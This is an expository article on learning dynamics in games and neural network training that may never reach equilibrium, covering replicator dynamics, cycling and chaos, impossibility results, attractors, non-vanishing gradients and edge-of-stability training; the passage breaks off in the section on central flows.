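# Analyzing training dynamics that never reach equilibrium

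## Equilibrium, transients and why training runs stop early

The study of training dynamics examines how a learning system's behaviour changes from step to step and where, if anywhere, those changes lead. The system may be a player adjusting to an opponent over repeated rounds, a population under natural selection or a neural network in training. Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several parties do. Game theory has mostly studied where learning ends up, and its central predictions concern equilibrium, a state in which no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Developers of machine-learning systems seldom wait for an equilibrium. They stop a run because of the budget, the schedule or a test result, often while the model's behaviour is still changing. Some learning processes never reach an equilibrium, however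 long they run.

### Games and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing among the actions. A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy gives each action a probability. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; the first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ. A player who randomly shows heads with probability one half is using a mixed strategy.

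A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. Matching pennies also has a single equilibrium, in which each player shows heads with probability one half.

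Biologists needed a stricter notion of equilibrium because a population has to withstand newcomers. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a small number of individuals using another strategy cannot displace it. Formally, strategy x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, x earns at least as much against x as y does, and if the two tie, x earns more against y than y earns against itself.

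The stag hunt shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be evolutionarily stable. Two hunters who both go for the stag earn 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 1. The game has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability two thirds. Stag and hare are each evolutionarily stable, but the mixture is not. A pure stag hunter earns 3 against the mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself. Against a stag hunter, however, another stag hunter earns 4 and the mixture earns only about 3.67, so a few extra stag hunters would multiply.

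### How a learning rule becomes a path

Where there are only two actions, one number describes a player's strategy: the probability of the first action. Two such players occupy a point in a square. A learning rule moves the point after each round, and the succession of points is a path through the space of strategies. The best-studied rule is the replicator dynamic, which comes from evolutionary biology:

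dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [fᵢ(x) − f̄(x)]

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, fᵢ(x) is the payoff that strategy earns against the current population, and f̄(x) is the average payoff. A strategy's share grows at a rate proportional to the share times the strategy's payoff advantage over the average. The same equation can describe a single player if xᵢ is the probability that the player uses strategy i.

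Let x be the share of cooperators in a population playing the prisoner's dilemma above. The equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is negative for every mixed population, so cooperation always declines. Starting from 99% cooperators, the share falls to 90% after about 1.2 units of time, to half after 2.5 and to 1% after 6.6. The population approaches universal defection, as the equilibrium analysis predicts, but if the process stopped after one unit of time, roughly 93% would still be cooperators.

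The connection with machine learning comes through a simple rule called Cross learning. A player takes action j and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. The rule raises the probability of j by r(1 − pⱼ) and lowers the probability of every other action i by r·pᵢ. If j had probability 0.6 and earned 0.5, its probability rises to 0.8. Now average over what the player might have done. Write Rᵢ for the expected reward of action i. With probability pᵢ the player takes action i and its probability rises by Rᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average; with probability pⱼ the player takes some other action j, and i loses Rⱼpᵢ. The terms add up to

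pᵢ [Rᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼRⱼ],

which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. A single round can still go the wrong way by luck. If each update is very small, though, thousands of rounds go by before the probabilities move appreciably, and the luck averages out. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that in this limit the learning process converges to the replicator dynamic. Bloembergen and colleagues checked the match by simulation, multiplying each update by 0.001, and the learners' paths lay along the predicted curves.

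In a working paper of the same title, Börgers and Sarin found that a version of the learning model that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions still contains the replicator dynamic, but mixed with probability matching, in which a learner tends to choose options in proportion to how often they succeed. The replicator equation approximates this kind of learning over any finite interval, as Ianni points out in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement*, but that does not by itself establish where the noisy process ends up. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2008), in *Expected Motion in 2x2 Symmetric Games Played by Reinforcement Learners*, likewise describe the average motion as especially relevant to the early, changing part of the process when learning rates are small. This restriction to finite time is convenient for studying unfinished training, because the mathematics is most reliable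 over the period of interest.

Equations can also describe the paths that more elaborate learners follow. For Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, the result is the replicator equation plus a term for exploration. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) derives equations for three common algorithms in environments that change state as the agents act. Some of the resulting paths converged to a fixed point, others cycled indefinitely, and others were chaotic.

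A rest point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator dynamic (Tuyls and Parsons, 2007, *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*), but some rest points are not equilibria. For example, a population made up entirely of cooperators does not change, because the equation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses. An attractor is a set of states (a point, a cycle or something more complex) that nearby paths approach and stay near. Its basin is the set of starting points whose paths lead to it. A saddle is a rest point that attracts paths from some directions and repels them in others.

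The stag hunt with two learning players has all of these. It has two attractors, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The mixed equilibrium, where each player hunts stag with probability two thirds, is a saddle on the boundary between their basins. If the first player starts with a 0.60 probability of hunting stag, both end up hunting stag when the second starts at 0.74, but hare when the second starts at 0.72. The two runs look much alike at first because both head towards the saddle. In the run that ends with hare, the first player's probability of hunting stag rises from 0.60 to about 0.63 before falling towards zero.

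The part of a path before the system reaches its long-run behaviour is the transient. The name implies nothing about duration.

### The case for studying the transient

Economists argued that transients matter before machine-learning researchers did. In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) compared experiments on three games whose perfect equilibria all give nearly everything to one player. Perfect equilibrium is a refinement of Nash equilibrium that excludes threats a player would not carry out. In a market game, typically nine buyers bid for one seller's object. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 1,000 tokens and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Subjects in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States played ten rounds of one of these two games, against changing opponents.

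The market game reached its equilibrium in all four countries by the tenth round. The ultimatum game stayed far from its equilibrium, in which the proposer demands 995 or 1,000 tokens. The most common demand in the first round was 500 in all four countries. By the tenth round, it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia and had risen only to 600 in Israel, while demands in Japan clustered at 550 and 600. The populations had moved further apart with experience. In the third game, about paying for a public good, the equilibrium outcome was the most common one by the tenth round.

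Roth and Erev then simulated learners that add each payoff to a running tally for the strategy that earned it. The simulations reproduced the main features of all three games, including the drift between countries. Variants of the model with different long-run limits made similar predictions for the middle of the process, so the data could hardly have distinguished them by those limits. Roth and Erev compared this to a coastline. Even if every coast eventually becomes a sandy beach, the difference between granite and sandstone explains why some still have cliffs. Ten rounds cannot show that ultimatum players would never reach equilibrium, but the equilibrium was a poor guide to what people did in the time they had.

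A similar dispute reached multi-agent learning a decade later. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, objected to the habit of inventing a learning rule and then proving that it converges to Nash equilibrium in certain games. They doubted that convergence was the right measure and asked why so few results concerned the payoffs learners receive. They accepted that equilibria become more informative as the game gets simpler and the repetition longer. Tuyls and Parsons replied that this undervalued equilibria, because groups of learners end up at stable rest points, and the replicator equation that locates those points also gives the intermediate states. Bloembergen and colleagues later drew a more radical conclusion, that the evolutionary approach lets researchers leave the static equilibrium and "focus instead on the transient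 dynamics".

The two positions are mathematically compatible but differ over how long it takes to reach equilibrium. By the test Shoham and colleagues proposed, large-scale model training is poorly suited to equilibrium prediction because the space of possible behaviours is enormous and there is usually only one run.

### How developers train a language model, and why they stop

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures error on the training data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training.

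*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the typical training sequence behind Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 first pretrained the models on a very large body of text, then mid-trained them on a further selection and extended them to longer documents. It then fine-tuned them on worked examples. In preference tuning, the models learned from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the models generated answers, a program checked them, and training made the rewarded ones more likely.

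Each training stage has its own objective. In a replication on the smaller OLMo 2 model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), mid-training started from the checkpoint at step 1,907,359 of pretraining and used the prediction loss on all text. Fine-tuning then computed the loss only on the assistant's words, and reinforcement learning maximised a checker's score, with a small penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A model that had reached equilibrium under one objective would generally start changing again under the next.

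Reinforcement learning in that recipe compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. This partly resembles the replicator equation, but all the model's answers share the same weights, so a change that improves one kind of answer can alter many others. The game-theoretic results apply directly when several learners adapt to one another. A model learning from fixed text or a fixed checker has no opponent, so its training isn't a game, but the concepts of paths, attractors and transients apply in both cases.

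The stopping point, the step at which developers end a run and take its model for use, usually depends on the compute budget, the schedule and a test score, none of which requires the model's behaviour to have settled. The budget limits the run because every further step uses processor time. Developers also commonly choose the number of steps in advance and shrink the step size towards zero as the run approaches that number. They use the test score either to keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out problems or to stop once improvement no longer seems worth the cost.

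Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is an unusually clear example of a model released before it had stopped improving. After the release, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, making further passes over the same data. According to an Ai2 statement quoted by VentureBeat, the model's score rose by more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

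### Four meanings of "converged"

When researchers say a run has converged, they may mean that the weights have stopped moving, the loss has stopped falling, the behaviour has stopped changing, or the time average has settled. The time average is the average of all the strategies used during the run, unlike the final policy, which is the strategy in use when the run stops.

A model's weights can keep changing while its loss and behaviour stay the same. For example, a toy model whose output is the product of two weights gives 6 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, and it can move between those settings without changing its loss or behaviour. Large networks contain many such redundancies, and a later section covers the evidence that their weights do keep moving. Conversely, weights may stop moving only because the schedule has reduced the step size to zero, in which case restarting with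 larger steps could move them again.

When the data is fixed and there are no other learners, freezing the weights fixes the loss and the behaviour, although the time average keeps moving towards the strategy that those weights produce. With a second learner, the loss and behaviour can change even if the weights are frozen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the underlying point that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen and incorrect when all of them are learning. For example, a player that always copies its opponent's last move has nothing to adjust, but its moves and losses still vary as the opponent learns.

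A flat loss is weak evidence that a model's behavior in rare situations has stopped changing, because the loss is an average. If one kind of prompt makes up a hundred-thousandth of the data, the model's answers to it can change drastically while the average shifts only in the fifth decimal place. The loss can also fall while the model's answers stay the same. If a model always gives its most probable answer, and the probability of the right one rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the loss on that question falls from about 0.105 to 0.010, but the answer doesn't change.

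A model's traits, meaning measurable properties of its outputs or internal activity, can settle at different times. The research group AIML-TUDA gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model roughly one more pass of reinforcement learning (1,850 steps) with the same recipe. *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, AIML-TUDA's description of the resulting model, reports that instruction following and safety improved while reasoning held steady. A developer who tracked only the reasoning scores could reasonably have concluded that the original run was finished.

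In matching pennies under the replicator dynamic, the two players circle the equilibrium forever, but their time-averaged strategies converge to it. Suppose x and y are the players' probabilities of heads, and each win pays 1. The first player's log-odds, ln[x/(1 − x)], then change at the rate 2y − 1. The log-odds return to their starting value after a full lap, so 2y − 1 averages zero over the lap and y averages exactly one half. The same argument shows that x also averages one half. The strategy at the end of a run can still be far from equilibrium. If the run stops when the first player is showing heads 90% of the time, that player will win only one game in ten against an opponent who always shows tails, whereas the equilibrium strategy would win half the time on average.

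The average can also lag behind the learner's current strategy. A learner that plays one strategy for 900 steps and another for the next 100 may have settled permanently on the second, but its average is still nine tenths the first. Users ordinarily receive the final policy, so a guarantee about the average does not necessarily apply to it.

When training stops, then, the developer has one model, perhaps a series of checkpoints, and some measurements taken along the way. What can we infer from these about how the model will behave in use, and how it would behave if training continued?

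## Checking whether learning in a game can settle

The payoffs and the learning rule often show, before a run begins, whether it is reasonable to expect an equilibrium. The same rule can settle in one game and circle forever in another. In some games only the policy's time average settles, so the final policy depends on when the run stops.

### Games in which learning converges

A potential game has a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when only that player switches strategy. The stag hunt from the previous section is a potential game: the potential is 1 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare and 0 if they differ. Under the replicator dynamic, the potential rises at a rate equal to the variance of each player's payoffs across actions, summed over the players. It therefore keeps rising until every action a player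 still uses earns that player the same payoff. The final policy converges, and the time average converges to the same point. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) states that this point is typically a pure equilibrium.

This result assumes small steps. Congestion games, such as drivers choosing between roads, are potential games. A common learning rule with a constant step size can still cycle or become chaotic in them, according to work cited in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022).

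Strictly monotone games suit learners that adjust a continuous action by following the gradient of their own payoff. Write vᵢ(x) for player i's gradient when the players' joint action is x. The game is strictly monotone if, for any two different joint actions x and y,

Σᵢ (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0.

Such a game has at most one equilibrium, and if it has one, following the gradients in small steps always reduces the distance to it. Suppose one player picks a number x and earns xy − cx²/2, while the other picks y and earns −xy − cy²/2. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, and the squared distance from it, x² + y², changes at the rate −2c(x² + y²). If c is 0.1, the distance halves about every 7 units of time, so the final policy converges. If c is zero, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

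The term with c is a penalty that grows as a player moves further out. A game defined by a finite table of payoffs has no such penalty, because a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. These games are therefore never strictly monotone unless the designer adds something, such as a bonus for randomising.

In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, many standard rules guarantee convergence only for the time average of the policies. The guarantee comes from bounds on regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. Some algorithms also bring the final policy to equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues list optimistic mirror descent and the extra-gradient method, which both correct each update with an estimate of where the next one will lead.

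### The orbit in matching pennies

With x and y again the players' probabilities of heads, and a win paying 1, the replicator equations for matching pennies are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The first player, who wants the coins to match, moves towards whichever side the second favours, and the second moves away from whichever side the first favours. Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, prove that the players' KL divergences from equilibrium, added together, stay constant along any such path. In this game the sum is

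−½ ln[16 x(1 − x) y(1 − y)],

so it stays constant if the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) does. The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate (1 − 2x)(2y − 1), the logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the rate (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and these cancel.

Suppose the first player starts at 70% heads and the second at 50%. The product is 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.0525, which corresponds to a summed divergence of about 0.087 nats. Because y(1 − y) is never more than 0.25, x(1 − x) cannot fall below 0.21, which keeps x between 0.3 and 0.7.

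The second player responds to the surplus of heads by showing more tails, and the first player follows. After about 6.6 units of time, the first player is at 30% heads and the second is back at 50%. A full lap takes about 13.1 units. A developer could therefore stop this run with the first player anywhere from 30% to 70% heads. If the stopping time were random, the first player would have about a two-thirds chance of being more than ten percentage points from equilibrium, and running ten times as long wouldn't change that.

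Nearby paths neither approach the orbit nor move away from it, so the orbit is not an attractor. A small disturbance moves the players to a different orbit, where they stay.

The same conservation law applies to every two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. If no equilibrium uses a particular action, that action dies out, and play can keep circling among the rest. You can therefore check whether learning can settle by solving for the equilibria and seeing which actions they use. If the only equilibrium is pure, the final policy converges to it. If the players must mix, the replicator dynamic will generally keep moving.

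With more actions or players, the paths need not be simple loops. Boone and Piliouras prove that almost every path still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. Changing the learning rule may not make the paths settle. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras found the same recurrence across a broad family of rules, even when the players use different rules from each other.

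### Why finite steps spiral outward

The replicator dynamic describes infinitely small updates. Its step-by-step counterpart, multiplicative weights, multiplies each action's weight by exp(η × payoff), where η is the step size. In matching pennies, each update adds η(2y − 1) to the first player's log-odds of heads and subtracts η(2x − 1) from the second player's.

On a graph of the two log-odds, the orbits are closed convex curves around the equilibrium. Each update moves the players along the tangent to their current orbit. Since a tangent to a convex curve lies outside it, every update puts them on a slightly larger orbit. A smaller step slows this drift but doesn't stop it. With η = 0.1, the run that started at 70% reaches about 73% after one lap, and 90% after roughly a thousand updates.

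*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, not just matching pennies, multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. Players drift towards the boundary, where they almost never use some actions, even if the equilibrium requires every action. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends the result to a randomised version of the rule. More careful ways of discretising the equations can restore the recurrence, but they don't make the final policy converge.

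### Whether any rule always reaches equilibrium

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under a particular definition of convergence, no learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game, so a better rule could not eliminate all of these failures.

The theorem covers any dynamic that is deterministic, continuous and memoryless, meaning that the players' current mixed strategies alone determine how those strategies change next, and nearby starting points stay close over short times. The players need not act selfishly or sensibly, and they may know one another's payoffs. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness or the history of play, so it doesn't apply directly to most neural-network training, which samples data randomly and often uses optimisers that keep a running average of past gradients.

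Milionis and colleagues count a dynamic as convergent only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small the permitted nudges are. Rest points and cycles qualify, and so does every point in matching pennies. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every dynamic of this kind moves towards its chain recurrent set.

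This is a strict standard. The replicator dynamic fails it even in the prisoner's dilemma, only because universal cooperation is an unstable rest point.

The exact version of the theorem concerns one game with three strategies per player, a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. No dynamic can draw every starting point to this loop. The space of mixed strategies has no holes, so a set that attracts all of it can't have a hole, as a loop does. The game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain exact coincidences that almost any small change would destroy.

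For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a dynamic that converges. It moves every player straight towards one equilibrium chosen in advance, slowing down as the players have less to gain by deviating. It is useless as a learning method because it requires knowing the equilibrium beforehand.

A second version of the theorem covers approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. It applies to a set of games with positive measure, so a randomly chosen game has some chance of being in the set. For the original game, the argument holds for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

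The approximate version of the theorem rules out a dynamic whose chain recurrent points are all the approximate equilibria and nothing else. This shows that the set of equilibria can't fully describe long-run behaviour, but not that players can never reach an equilibrium. Most of the games it covers are nondegenerate, so the straight-line dynamic still takes players to an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one.

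An older result is closer to how people train agents. In *Uncoupled dynamics do not lead to Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied uncoupled rules, in which each player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs but not on the other players'. They proved that no deterministic uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game. An agent that follows the gradient of its own reward is uncoupled, but the straight-line dynamic isn't, because finding an equilibrium requires everyone's payoffs. According to Milionis and colleagues, Hart and Mas-Colell later found a random uncoupled rule that does converge to approximate equilibria.

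Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, ask whether players could efficiently compute the steps of a convergent dynamic. They start by separating three grades of convergence:

- Under plain convergence, every path ends at some equilibrium.
- Uniform convergence also requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the players reach equilibrium.
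- Global convergence, the grade in the impossibility theorem, further requires every equilibrium to be a rest point and the Lyapunov function to take the same value across each connected group of equilibria.

Dynamics that meet the first two grades exist, but Biggar and colleagues show that the ones they construct are probably intractable. A single step of the straight-line dynamic gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues provide an efficient method for finding any equilibrium on a given line. If players could compute the step efficiently, they could therefore find an equilibrium efficiently in any game. This would imply P = PPAD, which most computer scientists believe is false.

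Biggar and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if a convergent dynamic and its Lyapunov function were both efficient to compute, then PPAD and CLS, two other complexity classes that most researchers think are different, would be equal. They leave open the stronger conjecture that no efficiently computable rule converges in every game unless P = PPAD. They also show that a common style of proof, which treats the dynamic as a black box and only queries its steps, is unlikely to settle this conjecture.

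Even if an efficiently computable rule for reaching equilibrium exists, it could need exponentially many steps to get there, so its existence may not matter much to a developer with a limited budget.

### Cycles and chaos in common learning rules

General theorems don't show how often ordinary learners fail to settle. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, using a setting that should favour convergence. Several players jointly control a system with linear dynamics, and each adjusts a linear control policy by following the gradient of its own quadratic cost. With a single player, this method converges from any starting point near the optimum. With several, the learners can only come to rest at Nash equilibria.

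Players can still fail to reach an equilibrium, because some equilibria are saddles. Players who start at random near a saddle will almost surely move away from it. Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 two-player games at each of many cost and control settings and found a saddle in 0% to 25% of the games, depending on the setting. In two of these games, they started the players close to the equilibrium, and the players settled into a limit cycle, a closed path that attracts nearby paths. The time-averaged strategies did not converge to the equilibrium either, so averaging, which works in matching pennies, would not have helped.

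These cycles can persist however small the steps are, unlike the outward spiral in matching pennies. The zero-sum versions of these games don't have such saddles, and gradient learners converge in them if they start close enough. Matching pennies is also zero-sum, so knowing that a game is zero-sum isn't enough to tell whether the final policy will settle.

With two players and two actions each, four comparisons of payoffs are enough to classify the game. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, check which action is better for each player against each action of the other:

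- If one player has an action that is always better, the game has a single pure equilibrium.
- If the best responses lead to two stable pairs of actions, as in the stag hunt, there are two pure equilibria and a mixed one.
- If the best responses go round in a circle, as in matching pennies, the only equilibrium is mixed.

If someone drew all the payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution, one game in eight would be circular.

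Pangallo and colleagues analysed a flexible learning model that includes several well-known rules as special cases. Fast learning with circular best responses was enough to prevent convergence, and commonly led to limit cycles or chaos. Without circular best responses, fast learners soon reached a pure equilibrium. Learners that forgot quickly or responded weakly to payoffs settled in any game, but sometimes far from the Nash equilibrium, so a run that has settled is not necessarily at equilibrium.

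Even within the circular class, whether play settles depends on the learning rule. In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's entire history, and this converges in two-by-two games. Players who respond only to the opponent's latest move keep cycling. Fictitious play can also fail to converge when each player has three actions. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964 in which the players keep cycling and the length of each cycle grows exponentially.

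In a chaotic system, paths that start close together separate exponentially fast, so two training runs with nearly identical starting points can end with very different policies. Pangallo and colleagues found chaos in games with only two actions per player, although the motion stayed close to a regular cycle. Galla and Farmer had earlier found a much less predictable kind of chaos in games with many actions, especially when one player's gains tended to be the other's losses and the players had long memories. It may still be possible to forecast the range of policies a chaotic run visits, but probably not the policy at a distant stopping point.

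### Predicting attractors instead of equilibria

Since learning can end in cycles or chaos, some theorists propose predicting attractors instead of equilibria. One candidate, taken directly from Conley's theorem, is the chain component, a set of chain recurrent points that the system can travel between with arbitrarily small nudges. Every path approaches one of these components. In matching pennies, however, the component is the entire square of possible strategies, so the prediction excludes nothing. Milionis and colleagues also warn that the chain recurrent set can change greatly when the equations change slightly, and they favour coarser descriptions.

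Sink equilibria are easier to compute. They can be found from a graph with one node for each combination of pure strategies. An arrow connects two combinations if they differ in only one player's choice, and it points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of one or more combinations in which the arrows lead from each one to every other, and no arrow leaves the group. The prisoner's dilemma has one sink equilibrium, mutual defection, and the stag hunt has two. In matching pennies, the sink equilibrium is a cycle through all four combinations, and in Shapley's example it is a cycle through six of the nine.

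Every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium, so the number of attractors is finite. Researchers had conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved this with a two-player game that has two sink equilibria but only one attractor. The graph includes only switches between pure strategies, so it omits paths from one sink to the other that pass through mixed strategies.

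They also found a condition under which the graph correctly identifies the attractor in two-player games. It applies to every two-by-two part of the game in which exactly three of the four combinations belong to the sink. At the corner opposite the missing combination, the players' gains from leaving must not outweigh their losses. If this holds for every such part, the attractor consists of exactly the mixtures made up only of combinations in the sink. All two-player zero-sum games meet the condition, and so does Shapley's example.

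Biggar and colleagues would go further and redefine the outcome of a game as a mapping from the distribution of starting points to the resulting distribution over attractors. This suits machine learning in one respect, because developers usually know how they initialise their models.

The main objection is that attractors, like equilibria, describe behavior in the limit. In *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020), the expected time for a zero-sum system to return near its starting point grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 100 agents, recurrence could therefore be certain in theory but never appear in practice. An attractor can also be too large to be informative. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game whose only attractor is the whole strategy space, although every path that starts with positive probability on every action converges to a smaller part of it.

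Attractors can support a claim about a run that stops early, because each has a surrounding region that paths never leave once they enter. In the stag hunt, if both players hunt stag with probability above two thirds, both probabilities can only rise under the replicator dynamic. A developer who sees a run enter that region can rule out a return to hare hunting without waiting for convergence, as long as the payoffs and the learning rule stay the same.

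Finding such a region requires a game small enough to analyse. The preference graph has a node for every combination of strategies. In many large games with compact descriptions, even basic questions about sink equilibria are PSPACE-complete, so they probably have no efficient solution. Nobody can list all of a language model's possible behaviours, so researchers have to use measurements of the training run to judge whether it has settled.

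## Checking whether a neural network has stopped changing

Developers usually look at the loss curve first, but it can be flat while the weights are still changing and the loss could still fall. Suppose a model has one weight, x, and its loss is 100x². Each gradient descent update subtracts the slope, 200x, multiplied by the step size (the learning rate). With a step size of 0.01 and a starting weight of 0.1, the first update takes the weight to −0.1 and the next takes it back to 0.1. The loss is 1 at both points, so the curve stays flat while the weight keeps alternating between them. If the developer halves the step size, the next update takes the weight to zero and the loss falls from 1 to 0.

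### Gradients that do not vanish

Optimisation theory usually describes convergence as reaching a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, checked whether this happens in practice. They trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. They used the standard schedule, which starts with a step size of 0.1 and cuts it tenfold every 30 epochs. The loss levelled off within each 30-epoch period, but the gradient norm, which measures how steep the loss is, stayed roughly the same.

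Reducing the step size didn't bring the gradient norm closer to zero. The norm was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with a constant step size of 0.1, but reached about 2 with 0.001. Longer training didn't help either. A run with a step size of 0.01 made no clear progress after about 50 epochs, and its gradient norm was still far from zero after 300. Measurement error can't explain why the norm stayed above zero. Small samples of images inflate the estimated norm, but the estimate levelled off at about 0.70 as the sample grew to 160,000 images.

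Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Transformer-XL, a language model trained on the WT103 text dataset. The exception was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image collection. That network could fit its training data almost perfectly, and its gradient norm went to zero. Large language models generally can't fit all their pretraining text, so they are more like the ImageNet case.

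The loss curve looks flat partly because developers usually average the loss over an epoch while the weights are changing. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the loss on the whole dataset using only the weights at the end of each epoch, the curve was much more jagged.

They proposed looking for convergence in the distribution of the weights rather than in the weights. The distribution gives how often the run visits each region of weight space. It is an invariant measure if applying one more training step to weights drawn from it leaves the distribution unchanged. In the one-weight example, the weight spends half its time at 0.1 and half at −0.1. Each update swaps the two values, so the distribution and the average of any quantity that depends on the weight stay the same.

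Their theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of data, with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Under the theorem, the change in loss per step, averaged over the first n steps, shrinks towards zero at a rate of about 1/√n. The theorem assumes a limited step size, standard activation functions and initial weights within a certain region. This region is tiny for a plain network. With a typical weight decay of 0.0001 and the common ReLU activation, the condition keeps the network's outputs below 0.0001, so the network could hardly do better than guessing uniformly. A second version needs only a loose bound on one layer, but it requires the last layer to use batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values.

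The theorem's conclusion is also weak. Apart from random noise, the average change over n steps is the difference between the first and last losses divided by n. For any bounded loss, this shrinks as n grows, even if the loss alternates between 1 and 2 forever. Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample by Jean-Christophe Yoccoz to show that the time-averaged loss may have no limit. They prove only that the distribution comes close to an invariant measure at some sequence of times, and they leave open what happens to the final weights. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that real networks keep changing than their theorem is.

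### Training at the edge of stability

The sharpness of the loss at a given set of weights is its curvature in the most strongly curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In the one-weight example, the sharpness is 200. If the sharpness is S and the step size is η, each update multiplies the weight by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 190, the factor is −0.9 and the bouncing dies out. With a sharpness of 210, the factor is −1.1 and each bounce is 10% larger than the last. The threshold between shrinking and growing bounces is a sharpness of 2/η.

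Traditional analyses assumed that sharpness stays below this threshold throughout training. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and other researchers found that a neural network's sharpness typically rises to the threshold and then hovers there, a regime they called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small image classifier trained with a step size of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the threshold, 200, at around step 2,900. The weights began to bounce further and further, and the loss rose. The sharpness then dropped below 200 and the bouncing died down. The cycle then repeated, but the loss still fell over the whole run.

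To see why the run doesn't blow up, write w̄ for the centre of the bouncing, u for its direction and x for the current displacement. The gradient at the displaced weights is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term changes sign with x and causes the bouncing. The last term depends on x², so it always has the same sign, and subtracting it moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Larger bounces therefore push the network more strongly towards flatter regions. Training otherwise tends to increase sharpness, for reasons that aren't yet understood, and the two effects balance when sharpness is near 2/η.

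Cohen and colleagues average out the bouncing to get an equation for the path of the average weights, which they call the central flow. When only one direction is unstable, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

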